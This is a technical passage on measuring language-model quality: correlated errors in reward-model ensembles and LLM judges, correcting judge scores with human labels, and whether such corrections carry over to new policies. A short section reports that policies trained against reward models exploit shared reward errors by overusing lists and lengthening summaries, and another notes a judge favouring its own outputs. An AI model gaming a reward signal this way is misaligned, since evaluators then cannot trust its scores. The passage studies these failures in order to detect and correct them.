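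Developers can increase the spread among an ensemble's members by rewarding them for disagreeing during training. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that this more than doubled the spread in ordinary language models. But the individual members became worse at predicting text, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit from the added spread. An evaluator therefore cannot assume a wider spread is a better estimate of the error.

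### What the members have in common

Disagreement is most useful when it comes from something the training data left undetermined. In the earlier example, the comparisons never varied whether an answer was in the user's language, so bootstrap refits from the same starting point all gave that feature the same weight. Ensemble members with different starting weights would disagree about that feature's weight, which could alert the evaluator to the gap in the data.

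How much the reward models disagree still depends on how widely the developer spreads their starting weights, much as the width of a posterior depends on the prior. *RewardUQ* keeps its ensembles diverse with an optional penalty on members that move far from their starting weights. An ordinary penalty on large weights would pull every member's weights towards zero and hide their disagreement.

Disagreement within an ensemble does not reveal errors that all of its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors by training policies to score well on their reward models. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. Lists made up roughly half of the replies from the policy trained on the ensemble, and from the policies trained on three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the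 training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When policies were trained for factual consistency, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are far from the training data.

LLM judges have many errors in common too. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

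k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Here ρ is the correlation between different judges' errors on the same items, not between one reward model's errors on different responses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models. At that correlation, the ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Wrong reference labels could inflate this estimate, but randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels raised it only to 0.23.

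Better judges did not have more independent errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with the reference labels on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies. Changing the training seed did little to make errors independent. Two judges that differed only in their seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models.

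Models can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models to classify how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they were all wrong. If their errors had been independent, almost none of the unanimous answers would have been wrong.

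Afrin and Shihab separate each member's error into a part c that is common to all members and a part u that is its own. If there are J members and the parts are independent, the variance of the error in their average score is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement between members depends only on u, because adding the same c to every score doesn't change how far apart the scores are. Afrin and Shihab apply this to single responses, but it also holds for the difference between two policies.

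Suppose c has a standard deviation of 0.10 and u has one of 0.05. With five members, the spread would be about 0.05, and an evaluator might report a standard error of 0.05/√5 = 0.022. The true standard error is √(0.10² + 0.05²/5) = 0.102, so a 95% interval based on the spread would contain the true value only about 33% of the time. With 100 members, the reported standard error would fall to 0.005 and coverage to about 8%, because the common error c would not shrink.

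An evaluator cannot detect an error that all members of the ensemble share from their scores alone. Suppose every member adds 0.1 to the reward for each extra 100 words. People might value length that much, or every member might overrate it. The scores would be the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs judgements from outside the ensemble to tell which is true.

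## How far can a small set of human labels correct the score?

An evaluator can find errors that every judge or reward model shares by paying people to label some of the policy's own responses. In the usual design, the judge scores a large set of n responses, and people label a much smaller set of m responses that the judge also scores. The evaluator uses the small set to see how often the judge is wrong, then corrects the judge's score on the large set.

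The judge from Section 1 passes 90% of good responses (its sensitivity, q₁) and fails 70% of bad ones (its specificity, q₀). If half of a policy's responses are good, the true rate θ is 0.5. The judge scores 10,000 responses and passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 of them. The naive 95% interval is 0.60 ± 0.01, which excludes θ.

People then label another 200 responses, drawn at random from the same policy, accepting 100 and rejecting 100. The judge passes 90 of the accepted responses and 30 of the rejected ones. The human labels alone give an estimate of 0.50 ± 0.069, so correcting the judge's score is worthwhile only if it gives a narrower interval.

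### Inverting the judge's error rates

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply their formula to LLM judges. The judge's expected pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ and replacing the unknown quantities with estimates gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1).

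The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. The corrected score is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.6 = 0.50.

The formula contains three estimates: the pass rate on the large set and the two error rates from the small one. If m₁ of the labelled responses are good and m₀ are bad, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J².

The three terms in the brackets are 0.000024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. The last two come from the 200 labels and make up 97% of the variance. Dividing the sum of all three by J² = 0.36 gives 0.00215, so the 95% half-width is 0.091. The interval now contains the true value, but it is wider than the interval from the labels alone.

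### Subtracting the judge's average error

The first-step error in a raw score is the judge's average error on the policy's responses, and the labelled set gives a direct estimate of it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts this estimate from the raw score:

θ̂ = p̂ − (average of judge's verdict minus human label, over the m labelled responses).

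If a pass or acceptance counts as 1, the judge's error is +1 on the 30 bad responses it passed, −1 on the 10 good ones it failed, and 0 on the other 160. The average error is (30 − 10)/200 = 0.10, so the corrected score is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

The variance is p(1 − p)/n plus the variance of the judge's errors divided by m. For pass/fail verdicts, this is

p(1 − p)/n + [ (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) + θ(1 − q₁) − (p − θ)² ] / m.

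The judge disagrees with people on 20% of responses, so the variance of its errors is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and the half-width of the PPI interval is 0.061. PPI does better here than the labels alone, which have a variance of 0.25. It would do worse with a judge that is right 70% of the time on both good and bad responses, because that judge's error variance is 0.30 and subtracting its errors would add more noise than it removed.

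The tuned form, PPI++, avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the judge. It starts from Ȳ, the share of labelled responses that people accepted, and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the two sets:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂_lab),

where p̂_lab is the judge's pass rate on the labelled set. A weight of λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The variance is

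θ(1 − θ)/m + λ²p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m) − 2λθ(1 − θ)J/m,

which is smallest when λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)(1 + m/n)]. In the example the best weight is 0.61 and the half-width is 0.055. Getting the same precision from labels alone would take about 316 of them, so the judge adds the equivalent of 116 labels to the 200.

Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimator fits the same formula, with λ = 1/J. All four options therefore differ only in one number.

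| Method | Weight λ | 95% half-width | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.069 | 200 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.61 | 0.055 | 316 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.061 | 257 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 0.091 | 116 |

Suppose the judge passes 62% of the labelled responses but 60% of the large set. Rogan–Gladen assumes the whole difference arises because the labelled set has more good responses, and divides it by J to estimate how many more. But some of the difference probably comes from the judge's random errors on the 200 labelled responses, so tuned PPI gives it a smaller weight.

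### What the judge can add

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. When the judge-scored set is very large, m labels become equivalent to m/(1 − ρ²) labels with tuned PPI and mρ²/(1 − ρ²) with Rogan–Gladen. In the example, ρ² is 0.375, so these limits are 320 and 120 labels. Having the judge score a million responses instead of 10,000 would add the equivalent of only about four labels to tuned PPI.

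Precision still has to come mostly from human labels. To get a half-width of 0.02 in the example, an evaluator would need about 1,600 labels with tuned PPI, compared with 2,400 without the judge.

Many evaluations will gain less than this. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. They found even smaller savings in their experiments. The theorem applies where help is most needed, when a new model is better than any available judge.

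The theorem limits Rogan–Gladen more severely. Rogan–Gladen beats the labels alone only when ρ² exceeds one half, the point at which tuned PPI doubles the effective number of labels. So when the labels are chosen at random and the judge is no better than the policy, an evaluator would do at least as well with the labels alone as with Rogan–Gladen.

Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with human-only evaluation for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, estimating the win rate of an older model, Alpaca-13B. Human-only evaluation had lower variance in every case, although the correction came close with the strongest judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6. On AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to have lower variance. They conclude that the better method depends on the task as well as the judge.

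Some judges' scores add almost no information to the human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' scores with workers' ratings and reports a ρ² of at most 0.085. At that level, the best linear correction can reduce the standard error by about 4%, as much as 9% more labels would. PPI removed most of the bias, but its intervals were wider than those from human labels alone at every budget tested. Replacing every judge score with a single constant, fitted to the workers' ratings, also left very little bias on average, so a small bias after correction doesn't show that the judge was useful.

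### When the labelled set has a different share of good responses

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also show that tuned PPI reaches the lowest possible large-sample variance for pass/fail verdicts. Both results assume that the evaluator chooses at random which responses to label.

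In the version of their paper published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lee and colleagues accept that Rogan–Gladen can have a higher variance, but defend it for cases where the share of good responses differs between the labelled set and the test set. The shares may differ because evaluators often collect human labels in advance, to study a judge's errors, and keep using them as new test responses arrive. Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased in large samples as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, because it never uses the labelled set's share of good responses.

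PPI does use it. If that share is θ_lab, the formula with weight λ has a bias of

(1 − λJ)(θ_lab − θ),

which is zero only when λ = 1/J. Suppose 60% of the labelled responses are good, compared with 50% of those being evaluated. The table gives the effect on the running example, using normal approximations.

| Method | Bias | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.10 | 18% |
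| Tuned PPI | 0.06 | 37% |
| PPI | 0.04 | 74% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0 | 95% |

Ordinary PPI and Rogan–Gladen have about the same typical error here, roughly 0.05, because PPI's lower variance offsets its bias. But PPI's interval does not reflect that bias. Tuned PPI is badly wrong when the labels are not a random sample, although it is the most precise method when they are.

Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern by simulation. They fixed the true rate at 0.5 in 1,000 test responses and varied it from 0.25 to 0.75 in 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased and every alternative they tried became biased. Landesberg and Narayan ran a similar test with a real judge, GPT-4o-mini, and included their own method, which fits a map from judge scores to labels. When they changed the share of good responses in the labelled set to 0.30 or 0.70, their method was off by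 0.14 in the same direction as the change, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. When the labelled and test sets had the same share, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen.

The disagreement is about whether a judge's error rates stay fixed when the share of good responses changes. They stay fixed if the evaluator changes the share by randomly sampling good and bad responses from a single pool in unusual proportions. The error rates probably change if the share changed because the prompts became harder, since harder prompts may also make bad answers more difficult to spot, which would lower the judge's specificity.

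*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimates error rates on a full benchmark and uses them to correct accuracy figures, most of them for easier subsets. Of the 35 corrected accuracies, 30 came out above 1, which is impossible, and for 28 of those the whole confidence interval was above 1. A Rogan–Gladen estimate exceeds 1 whenever the raw score is higher than the estimated sensitivity. In the running example, a raw score of 0.95 would become (0.95 − 0.30)/0.6 = 1.08. Software that cuts estimates off at 1, as Lee and colleagues' code does, would hide this warning sign.

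Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of responses, such as short and long ones. Doing so would help if length were the cause, but it would also divide a small number of labels into smaller groups.

Tuned PPI is the better choice when the evaluator can choose at random which of the policy's responses to label. Random selection satisfies the assumptions of both tuned PPI and Rogan–Gladen, and tuned PPI is more precise. Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when the labels already exist or come in fixed proportions, provided there is some reason to think the error rates carry over. Without such a reason, neither method is safe, and the evaluator needs new labels.

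### Tests on simulated and real judgements

Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 responses at a time, with true rates from 0.1 to 0.9, judge sensitivities and specificities from 0.6 to 0.8, and about 20, 100 or 200 labels. They repeated each setting 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from all the corrected estimates contained the true rate close to 90% of the time, except Rogan–Gladen's, which often contained it more frequently because they were so wide. When the judge was right 60% of the time on both kinds of response, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as tuned PPI's.

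They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, where the true win rate is known for each pair of models. Claude Opus 4 faced three opponents in 414 to 494 contests each, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they treated a random 10% of the votes as labels and hid the rest. Tuned PPI's 90% intervals had close to the intended coverage and averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width. Ordinary PPI's intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, most of the possible range.

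This shows that tuned PPI is the best of the corrections, but not that the judges helped. Ten percent of the votes is only 41 to 49 labels, which alone give a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide under the standard formula. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could add little information.

Lee and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, with six models and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They treated 10% of the votes as labels and repeated the split 100 times. The raw scores were biased for all six models. Rogan–Gladen removed most of the bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

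Correcting the scores did not always improve the ranking of the six models. The table shows how often each method ranked all six correctly.

| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's errors hardly affected the ranking, so with few labels the correction mainly added noise. Someone who only needs a ranking may do better with a good judge's raw scores, but needs labels to know whether the judge is good enough.

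In Fiedler's tests on exam questions, the corrected intervals were wider where the judge was worse. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers, and the answer key provided labels for about a third of the questions. In mathematics, where J was 0.40, Gemma's true accuracy was 0.738. The raw interval of 0.75 to 0.80 missed this value, but the Rogan–Gladen interval of 0.59 to 0.83 and the tuned PPI interval of 0.70 to 0.78 both included it. In biology, where J was only 0.09, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from 0 to 1. Tuned PPI gave 0.76 to 0.86, which just included the true value of 0.766. When J is close to zero, λ is too, and tuned PPI relies almost entirely on the human labels.

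### Choosing which responses to label

Lee and colleagues propose a way to make Rogan–Gladen more precise with the same number of labels. The evaluator first labels a pilot set, for example ten good and ten bad responses, to get rough error rates. The remaining labels then go mostly to the kind of response that contributes more uncertainty. The rule is

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p̂ − 1)√κ, where κ = (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁).

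In the running example, κ is 3 and the rule gives 107 bad responses and 93 good ones. The half-width barely changes, from 0.091 with an equal split to 0.090. The rule matters more when good responses are rare. If θ were 0.1, it would give 151 bad responses and 49 good ones, and the half-width would fall from 0.136 to 0.112.

A simple random sample would do slightly better in that case. It would contain about 180 bad responses and 20 good ones, giving a half-width of 0.104. The rule does worse because its derivation assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose raw score would be close to the true rate. Here the raw score is 0.36 and the true rate is 0.1. Labels alone would give a half-width of 0.042, and no split brings Rogan–Gladen close to that.

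The evaluator also has to find both good and bad responses without knowing in advance which are which. Choosing them by the judge's verdict would distort the estimated error rates. For example, if people labelled only responses that the judge had passed, the estimated specificity would be zero. The rule therefore suits an evaluator who already has a large pool of labelled responses and is deciding which to run through an expensive judge.

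### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Nearly all the uncertainty in the running example comes from not knowing the judge's error rates. If the evaluator knew them exactly, the interval around the best estimate would have a half-width of 0.016 instead of 0.055. But a small mistake in the assumed rates could put the true value far outside that narrower interval. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.95 when it was really 0.90, for example, would make the estimate about 0.04 too low.

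Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method chooses the true rate and the two error rates together to make all the judge's verdicts and human labels as probable as possible, while keeping each error rate within a range. Each range is a 75% credible interval based on the human labels, meaning that it has a 75% posterior probability of containing the error rate. In the running example, sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.86 and 0.93, and specificity between 0.64 and 0.75.

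The bounds matter when the judge's pass rate differs between the two sets. Without them, the fit can account for the difference partly by changing the share of good responses and partly by moving the error rates away from the rates estimated from the labels. The bounds limit this movement, which makes the estimate more stable when labels are scarce but biases it if the true error rates lie outside them.

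Shen and colleagues tested the method on the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments and on SafeRLHF, where it estimated how often Alpaca-7B's responses were unsafe. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of tuned PPI and similar methods, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. A second version divides responses into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately in each. Its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative, mostly when there were few labels.

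The paper's theory covers error rates fixed at a single value, but the method estimates its bounds from the same labels it then uses in the fit. The paper acknowledges that its analysis does not cover this reuse. The method may give a better estimate than tuned PPI, but the theory doesn't yet provide a 95% interval for that estimate.

### Ratings and reward-model scores

Rogan–Gladen needs more labels when there are more than two grades, because the evaluator has to estimate how often the judge confuses each grade with every other. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades and favoured the middle ones. It gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250. With 200 labels, the correction brought the count down to 265 on average but raised its standard error from 2 to 12.

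PPI works without modification on any numerical score, including a reward model's, as long as people can label the responses on a meaningful scale, such as acceptable or not. Tuned PPI uses the scores only through the difference between their averages on the labelled and unlabelled sets, so a constant added to every score cancels, and λ converts the reward's units into those of the labels. A zero point that varies from prompt to prompt adds noise but no bias if the labelled prompts are a random sample.

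A single weight may fail to use some of the information in the scores if their relationship to the labels is curved. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that rated responses 1, 2 or 3. True quality averaged 1 in the lowest group and 2 in the middle group, and they varied the top group's average from 3 to 9. Tuned PPI's intervals kept roughly the right coverage, but fitting a flexible curve, or a separate average for each rating, gave narrower intervals when the top group's average was far from 3. These estimators add the labelled responses' average residual to the fitted values, so a poor fit widens the interval but does not bias the estimate.

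### The cost of comparing policies

If two policies like the one in the example each have 200 labels and the samples are independent, tuned PPI gives a confidence interval for the difference between them with a half-width of 0.055 × √2 = 0.078. A true difference smaller than this would usually go undetected. Having people label both policies' answers to the same prompts can narrow the interval, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores.

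Even with human labels for both policies, the corrected score can be wrong when the judge is poor. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma was ahead of Qwen by 0.048. Tuned PPI with labels for both models estimated the lead at 0.142, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.20, which excludes 0.048.

The number of labels needed also grows with the number of policies. At 200 labels per policy, ten policies need 2,000 labels, and each new model version needs 200 more. Evaluators therefore have a strong incentive to label one policy's responses and reuse the correction for the others.

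## Does a correction learned on one policy hold for another?

Labels on one policy's responses show how a judge errs on that policy. An evaluator who applies a correction learned from those labels to a second policy assumes transport, which means that the correction still works there, at least on average.

Let s be the judge's score for a response. A calibration map f turns s into a calibrated score f(s), the average trusted label among labelled responses with that score. The residual is the trusted label minus the calibrated score, r* − f(s). For a new policy π′,

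V(π′) − E_π′[f(s)] = E_π′[r* − f(s)].

The left side is how far the average calibrated score falls below the policy's true value, and the right side is the mean residual. The two are equal by definition for any judge. Transport holds when the mean residual is zero. If it is negative, the calibrated scores for the policy are too high on average.

Transport can fail even if the judge treats both policies alike. The judge from Section 6 passes 90% of good responses and fails 70% of bad ones. When half of policy A's responses are good, 75% of those that pass and 12.5% of those that fail are good, so the calibration map assigns 0.75 to a pass and 0.125 to a fail. If 80% of policy B's responses are good, the judge passes 78% of them, and B's calibrated score is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.61, far below its true value of 0.80. A response that passes is more likely to be good when it comes from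 a better policy, and 92% of the B responses that pass are good.

The same effect explains the errors of up to 0.14 in Section 6, where Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of good responses in the labelled set. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both policies, whereas a calibration map assumes that a given score implies the same average quality for both.

### Same prompts, different answers

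A correction can also fail on a new policy when the prompts are identical, because a judge's bias can depend on a policy's style (Section 1). If the new policy writes longer answers or flatters the user more, a score of 80 may no longer imply the same quality as before, even if nobody is exploiting the judge. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies a similar failure that occurs when an evaluator applies one task's calibration map to another task.

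Fiedler shows that reusing one model's error rates for another can make a comparison less accurate. Qwen 2.5 was an existing model with labels and Gemma 3 was a challenger without any, so the Rogan–Gladen correction used Qwen's error rates for both. On biology questions, the judge, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was actually ahead by 0.048, but it trailed by 0.127 in the raw scores and by 0.330 in the corrected scores, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.49 for the corrected deficit.

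The correction made things worse because it divides by Youden's J. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the new policy differ from the reused values by Δq₁ and Δq₀, the bias in large samples is

[θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀] / J,

where θ is the new policy's true value and J comes from the labelled policy. Fiedler suggests labelling some responses from both policies and checking whether J differs between them. In biology the difference was clear. In mathematics its interval included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 0.089, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 0.003.

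Comparing J also fails to detect a judge that is more lenient towards one policy. If the judge passes 10 percentage points more of the new policy's good answers and 10 points more of its bad ones, J does not change, but the shared correction is biased by 0.10/J in the new policy's favour. Mistral Large came close to this pattern on engineering questions. It rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma's, and its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma ahead by 0.208 when its true lead was 0.012. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

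A judge may also favour its own output. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini judge short programs, using unit tests as the trusted labels. They fitted the map on programs by GPT-4o and applied it to GPT-4o-mini's own programs. The mean residual was −0.065, which they attribute to the model judging its own work.

Landesberg and Narayan's figures also fit the simpler explanation that the judge can barely tell good code from bad. They report a J of only 0.05 for judging code. If the judge had no such ability, its calibration map would give every policy about 0.874. GPT-4o's programs passed the tests 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 80.9%, a difference of exactly 0.065, so any policy with GPT-4o-mini's pass rate would get this residual. The two policies whose residuals looked fine had pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%, so they would have looked fine with a useless judge too.

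### How Causal Judge Evaluation works

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, fits a calibration map on one policy, includes the map's uncertainty in the interval, and then tests whether the map holds for each new policy.

The map comes from isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases as the judge's score rises. Suppose equal numbers of responses with scores of 60, 70 and 80 have average labels of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60. The last two averages are out of order, so the regression pools them and maps both scores to 0.65. This leaves the overall average unchanged. A two-stage version first combines the judge's score and the response length into one index, then fits the non-decreasing function to that index. A long response and a short one with the same judge score can then get different calibrated scores.

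The policy's estimated value is the average calibrated score plus a correction from the labelled responses:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ f(sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [r*ⱼ − f₋ⱼ(sⱼ)].

The first sum covers all n responses, and the second covers the m labelled ones. The map f₋ⱼ is fitted without the group of prompts that contains response j because isotonic regression makes the residuals on its own training data average exactly zero, so using the full map would make the correction vanish. The formula is a form of prediction-powered inference that uses a fitted map instead of the raw score. The second sum can remove the bias for a new policy only if the labelled responses came from that policy.

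The evaluator computes the interval by resampling prompts, refitting the map and recalculating the estimate 2,000 times. This takes little compute, unlike refitting a reward model, because the map has only one or two inputs.

In the last step, the audit, the evaluator gets trusted labels for 50 to 200 responses from each new policy and tests whether their mean residual differs from zero. If it doesn't, the evaluator reuses the map. If it does, the evaluator either fits a new map for that policy or declines to report the policy's absolute value.

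### The Chatbot Arena experiment

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five policies:

- Llama 3.3 70B, the base policy on which they fitted the map
- the same model and instructions with a different random seed
- the same model with instructions to imagine parallel universes and pick the answer that helps the user most
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
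- a policy told to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels at about 16 times the cost. Both are OpenAI models and received identical grading instructions. If both are biased toward long or confident answers, the experiment treats that bias as correct. It therefore tests whether a cheap model's scores can be mapped to an expensive model's, but not whether a mapping to human judgements would hold as well for another policy.

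Intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value (Section 1), mainly because the scores were biased. They were typically off by 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the sampling error with 1,000 prompts was only about 0.005.

Calibration reduced the typical error to about 0.02, but intervals computed as if the map were known were still far too narrow. Their coverage was between 15% and 52%, depending on the number of prompts and labels. A jackknife, which refits the map several times, leaving out a different group of labels each time, raised coverage to between 70% and 89%. The bootstrap with the residual correction reached 93% to 99%.

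The next table shows why, for cases where 5% of responses had labels. It divides each error by the standard error the method reported. If the intervals were right, these ratios would average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1.

| Method | Coverage | Average ratio | Standard deviation of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map treated as known | 22% | 1.52 | 9.01 |
| Jackknife | 80% | 0.48 | 3.11 |
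| Bootstrap with residual correction | 95% | 0.10 | 0.98 |

When the map was treated as known, the errors varied nine times as much as the reported standard error implied. The average error was small compared with this variation, so the main problem was ignored first-step error rather than bias. The bootstrap row changes both the estimate and how its uncertainty is measured, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

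All these coverage figures exclude the policy instructed to mislead. The method's 95% coverage applies only to policies to which the map transports.

When 5% of responses had labels, the map accounted for over 50% of the variance according to the paper's main text, but about 90% according to a figure and an appendix. The coverage results favour the higher number. Intervals that ignored the map's contribution would have had coverage of about 83% if that contribution were half of the variance, and 46% if it were 90%. Their actual coverage with 1,000 prompts was 21%. Even 90% may be too low, because the paper estimates the share with the jackknife, which understated the uncertainty.

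This share affects how an evaluator should spend a budget. Landesberg and Narayan show that the best ratio of labels to scored responses is the square root of the product of two ratios: the cost of a score to the cost of a label, and the variance per label to the variance per response. With their prices and the 90% figure, the best share of responses to label is about 17%, more than three times the 5% in their headline result.

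Calibration mattered much less for ranking. Raw scores put 90.9% of policy pairs in the right order, averaged over all settings. Calibrating by score alone raised this to 91.8%, and adding length raised it to 94.4%. Most of the gain came from length because a calibration map that only rises with the score rarely changes the order of two policies. Four of the ten pairs include the misleading policy, which is easy to place last. If every method ranked those four correctly, raw scores ranked about 85% of the other pairs correctly, and scores calibrated with length about 91%.

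### What the audit can detect

The misleading policy failed the audit with a mean residual of −0.31, so its calibrated score was far too high. The other three new policies passed. Landesberg and Narayan say that the misleading policy still ranked last, at about 0.48 compared with about 0.75 for the others. The 0.48 makes sense only as the uncorrected score, although they call it the corrected one. If it were corrected, the uncorrected score would have been 0.79, and the policy would have ranked above the others.

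An error of 0.31 is easy to find, but a typical evaluation depends more on whether the audit can detect an error about as large as the difference between two competing policies. That depends on the number of labels and the standard deviation of the residuals. The table gives the smallest bias that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. The standard deviation of 0.2 is an illustrative value for graded labels, and 0.4 is the value for the pass/fail judge in the running example.

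| Labels in the audit | Residual standard deviation 0.2 | Residual standard deviation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Landesberg and Narayan design their evaluations to detect differences of about 0.02 between policies. Detecting a bias that small would take about 800 labels per policy in the first case and over 3,000 in the second.

Suppose the true bias is 0.04, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the audit has 100 labels. The policy passes the audit 48% of the time, and whenever it does, the evaluator reports a narrow interval around a value that is wrong by 0.04. Landesberg and Narayan use a stricter threshold because they test four policies at once, which would raise the pass rate to 69%. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but missing a real bias is the greater danger here.

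The evaluator could add the mean residual from the audit to the calibrated score and include its uncertainty in the interval, rather than using the audit as a pass-or-fail test. Correcting the mean is enough for estimating a policy value, although Landesberg and Narayan advise against doing this by default because it "only fixes the mean". In the example above, the corrected interval would have a half-width of at least 0.039 and be valid whether or not the map transports. Reusing the map without this correction gives a narrower interval only by assuming that the remaining bias is zero. An audit large enough to justify that assumption would contain enough labels to estimate the policy's value about as precisely without it.

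Audits also reduce the savings. In the headline result, the method ranked about 99% of pairs correctly with labels on 5% of responses, at one-fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 grade every response. That cost assumes that all five policies share one set of about 250 labels, and it excludes audits. Auditing the other four policies would take another 200 to 800 labels in total. This adds little to the cost if GPT-5 provides the labels, but if people did, the labelling cost would rise to between 1.8 and 4.2 times the original.

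A policy can pass even a very large audit if the errors in its calibrated scores cancel. Suppose the scores are 0.10 too high on coding prompts and 0.10 too low on writing prompts. With equal numbers of each, the mean residual is zero and the estimate of the policy's overall value is right. But the estimate for coding alone would be 0.10 too high, and if 80% of real users' prompts were about coding, the overall estimate would be 0.06 too high. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing residuals separately for subgroups or for each tenth of the score range. With 100 labels, each tenth would have ten, enough to find only large errors.

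The method has a separate warning for scores outside the range seen in calibration. The map is flat beyond its lowest and highest labelled scores, so below that range it assigns the same value to a bad response and a much worse one. By default, the evaluator should not report an absolute value if more than 5% of a policy's scores fall outside the range and the map is flat at its ends. The evaluator also needs to repeat the audit over time, because the relationship between scores and labels can drift.

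### Reweighting old responses

An evaluator who has only logged responses from an old policy might try to score a new one by reweighting them. This is importance weighting. Each response counts in proportion to how much more likely the new policy π′ is to produce it than the old policy π₀:

V(π′) = E_π₀[w(x, y) r*(x, y)], where w(x, y) = π′(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

A logged response counts three times if the new policy gives it three times as often as the old one. This weighting is exact if the old policy can produce every response that the new one can. If the logged responses have trusted labels, it doesn't require assuming that the judge's errors carry over from the old policy to the new one.

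The weight for a response is a product over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few responses then dominate the average. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, 4,961 logged responses gave an effective sample size of only 20 to 35 for the three policies that differed from the base policy.

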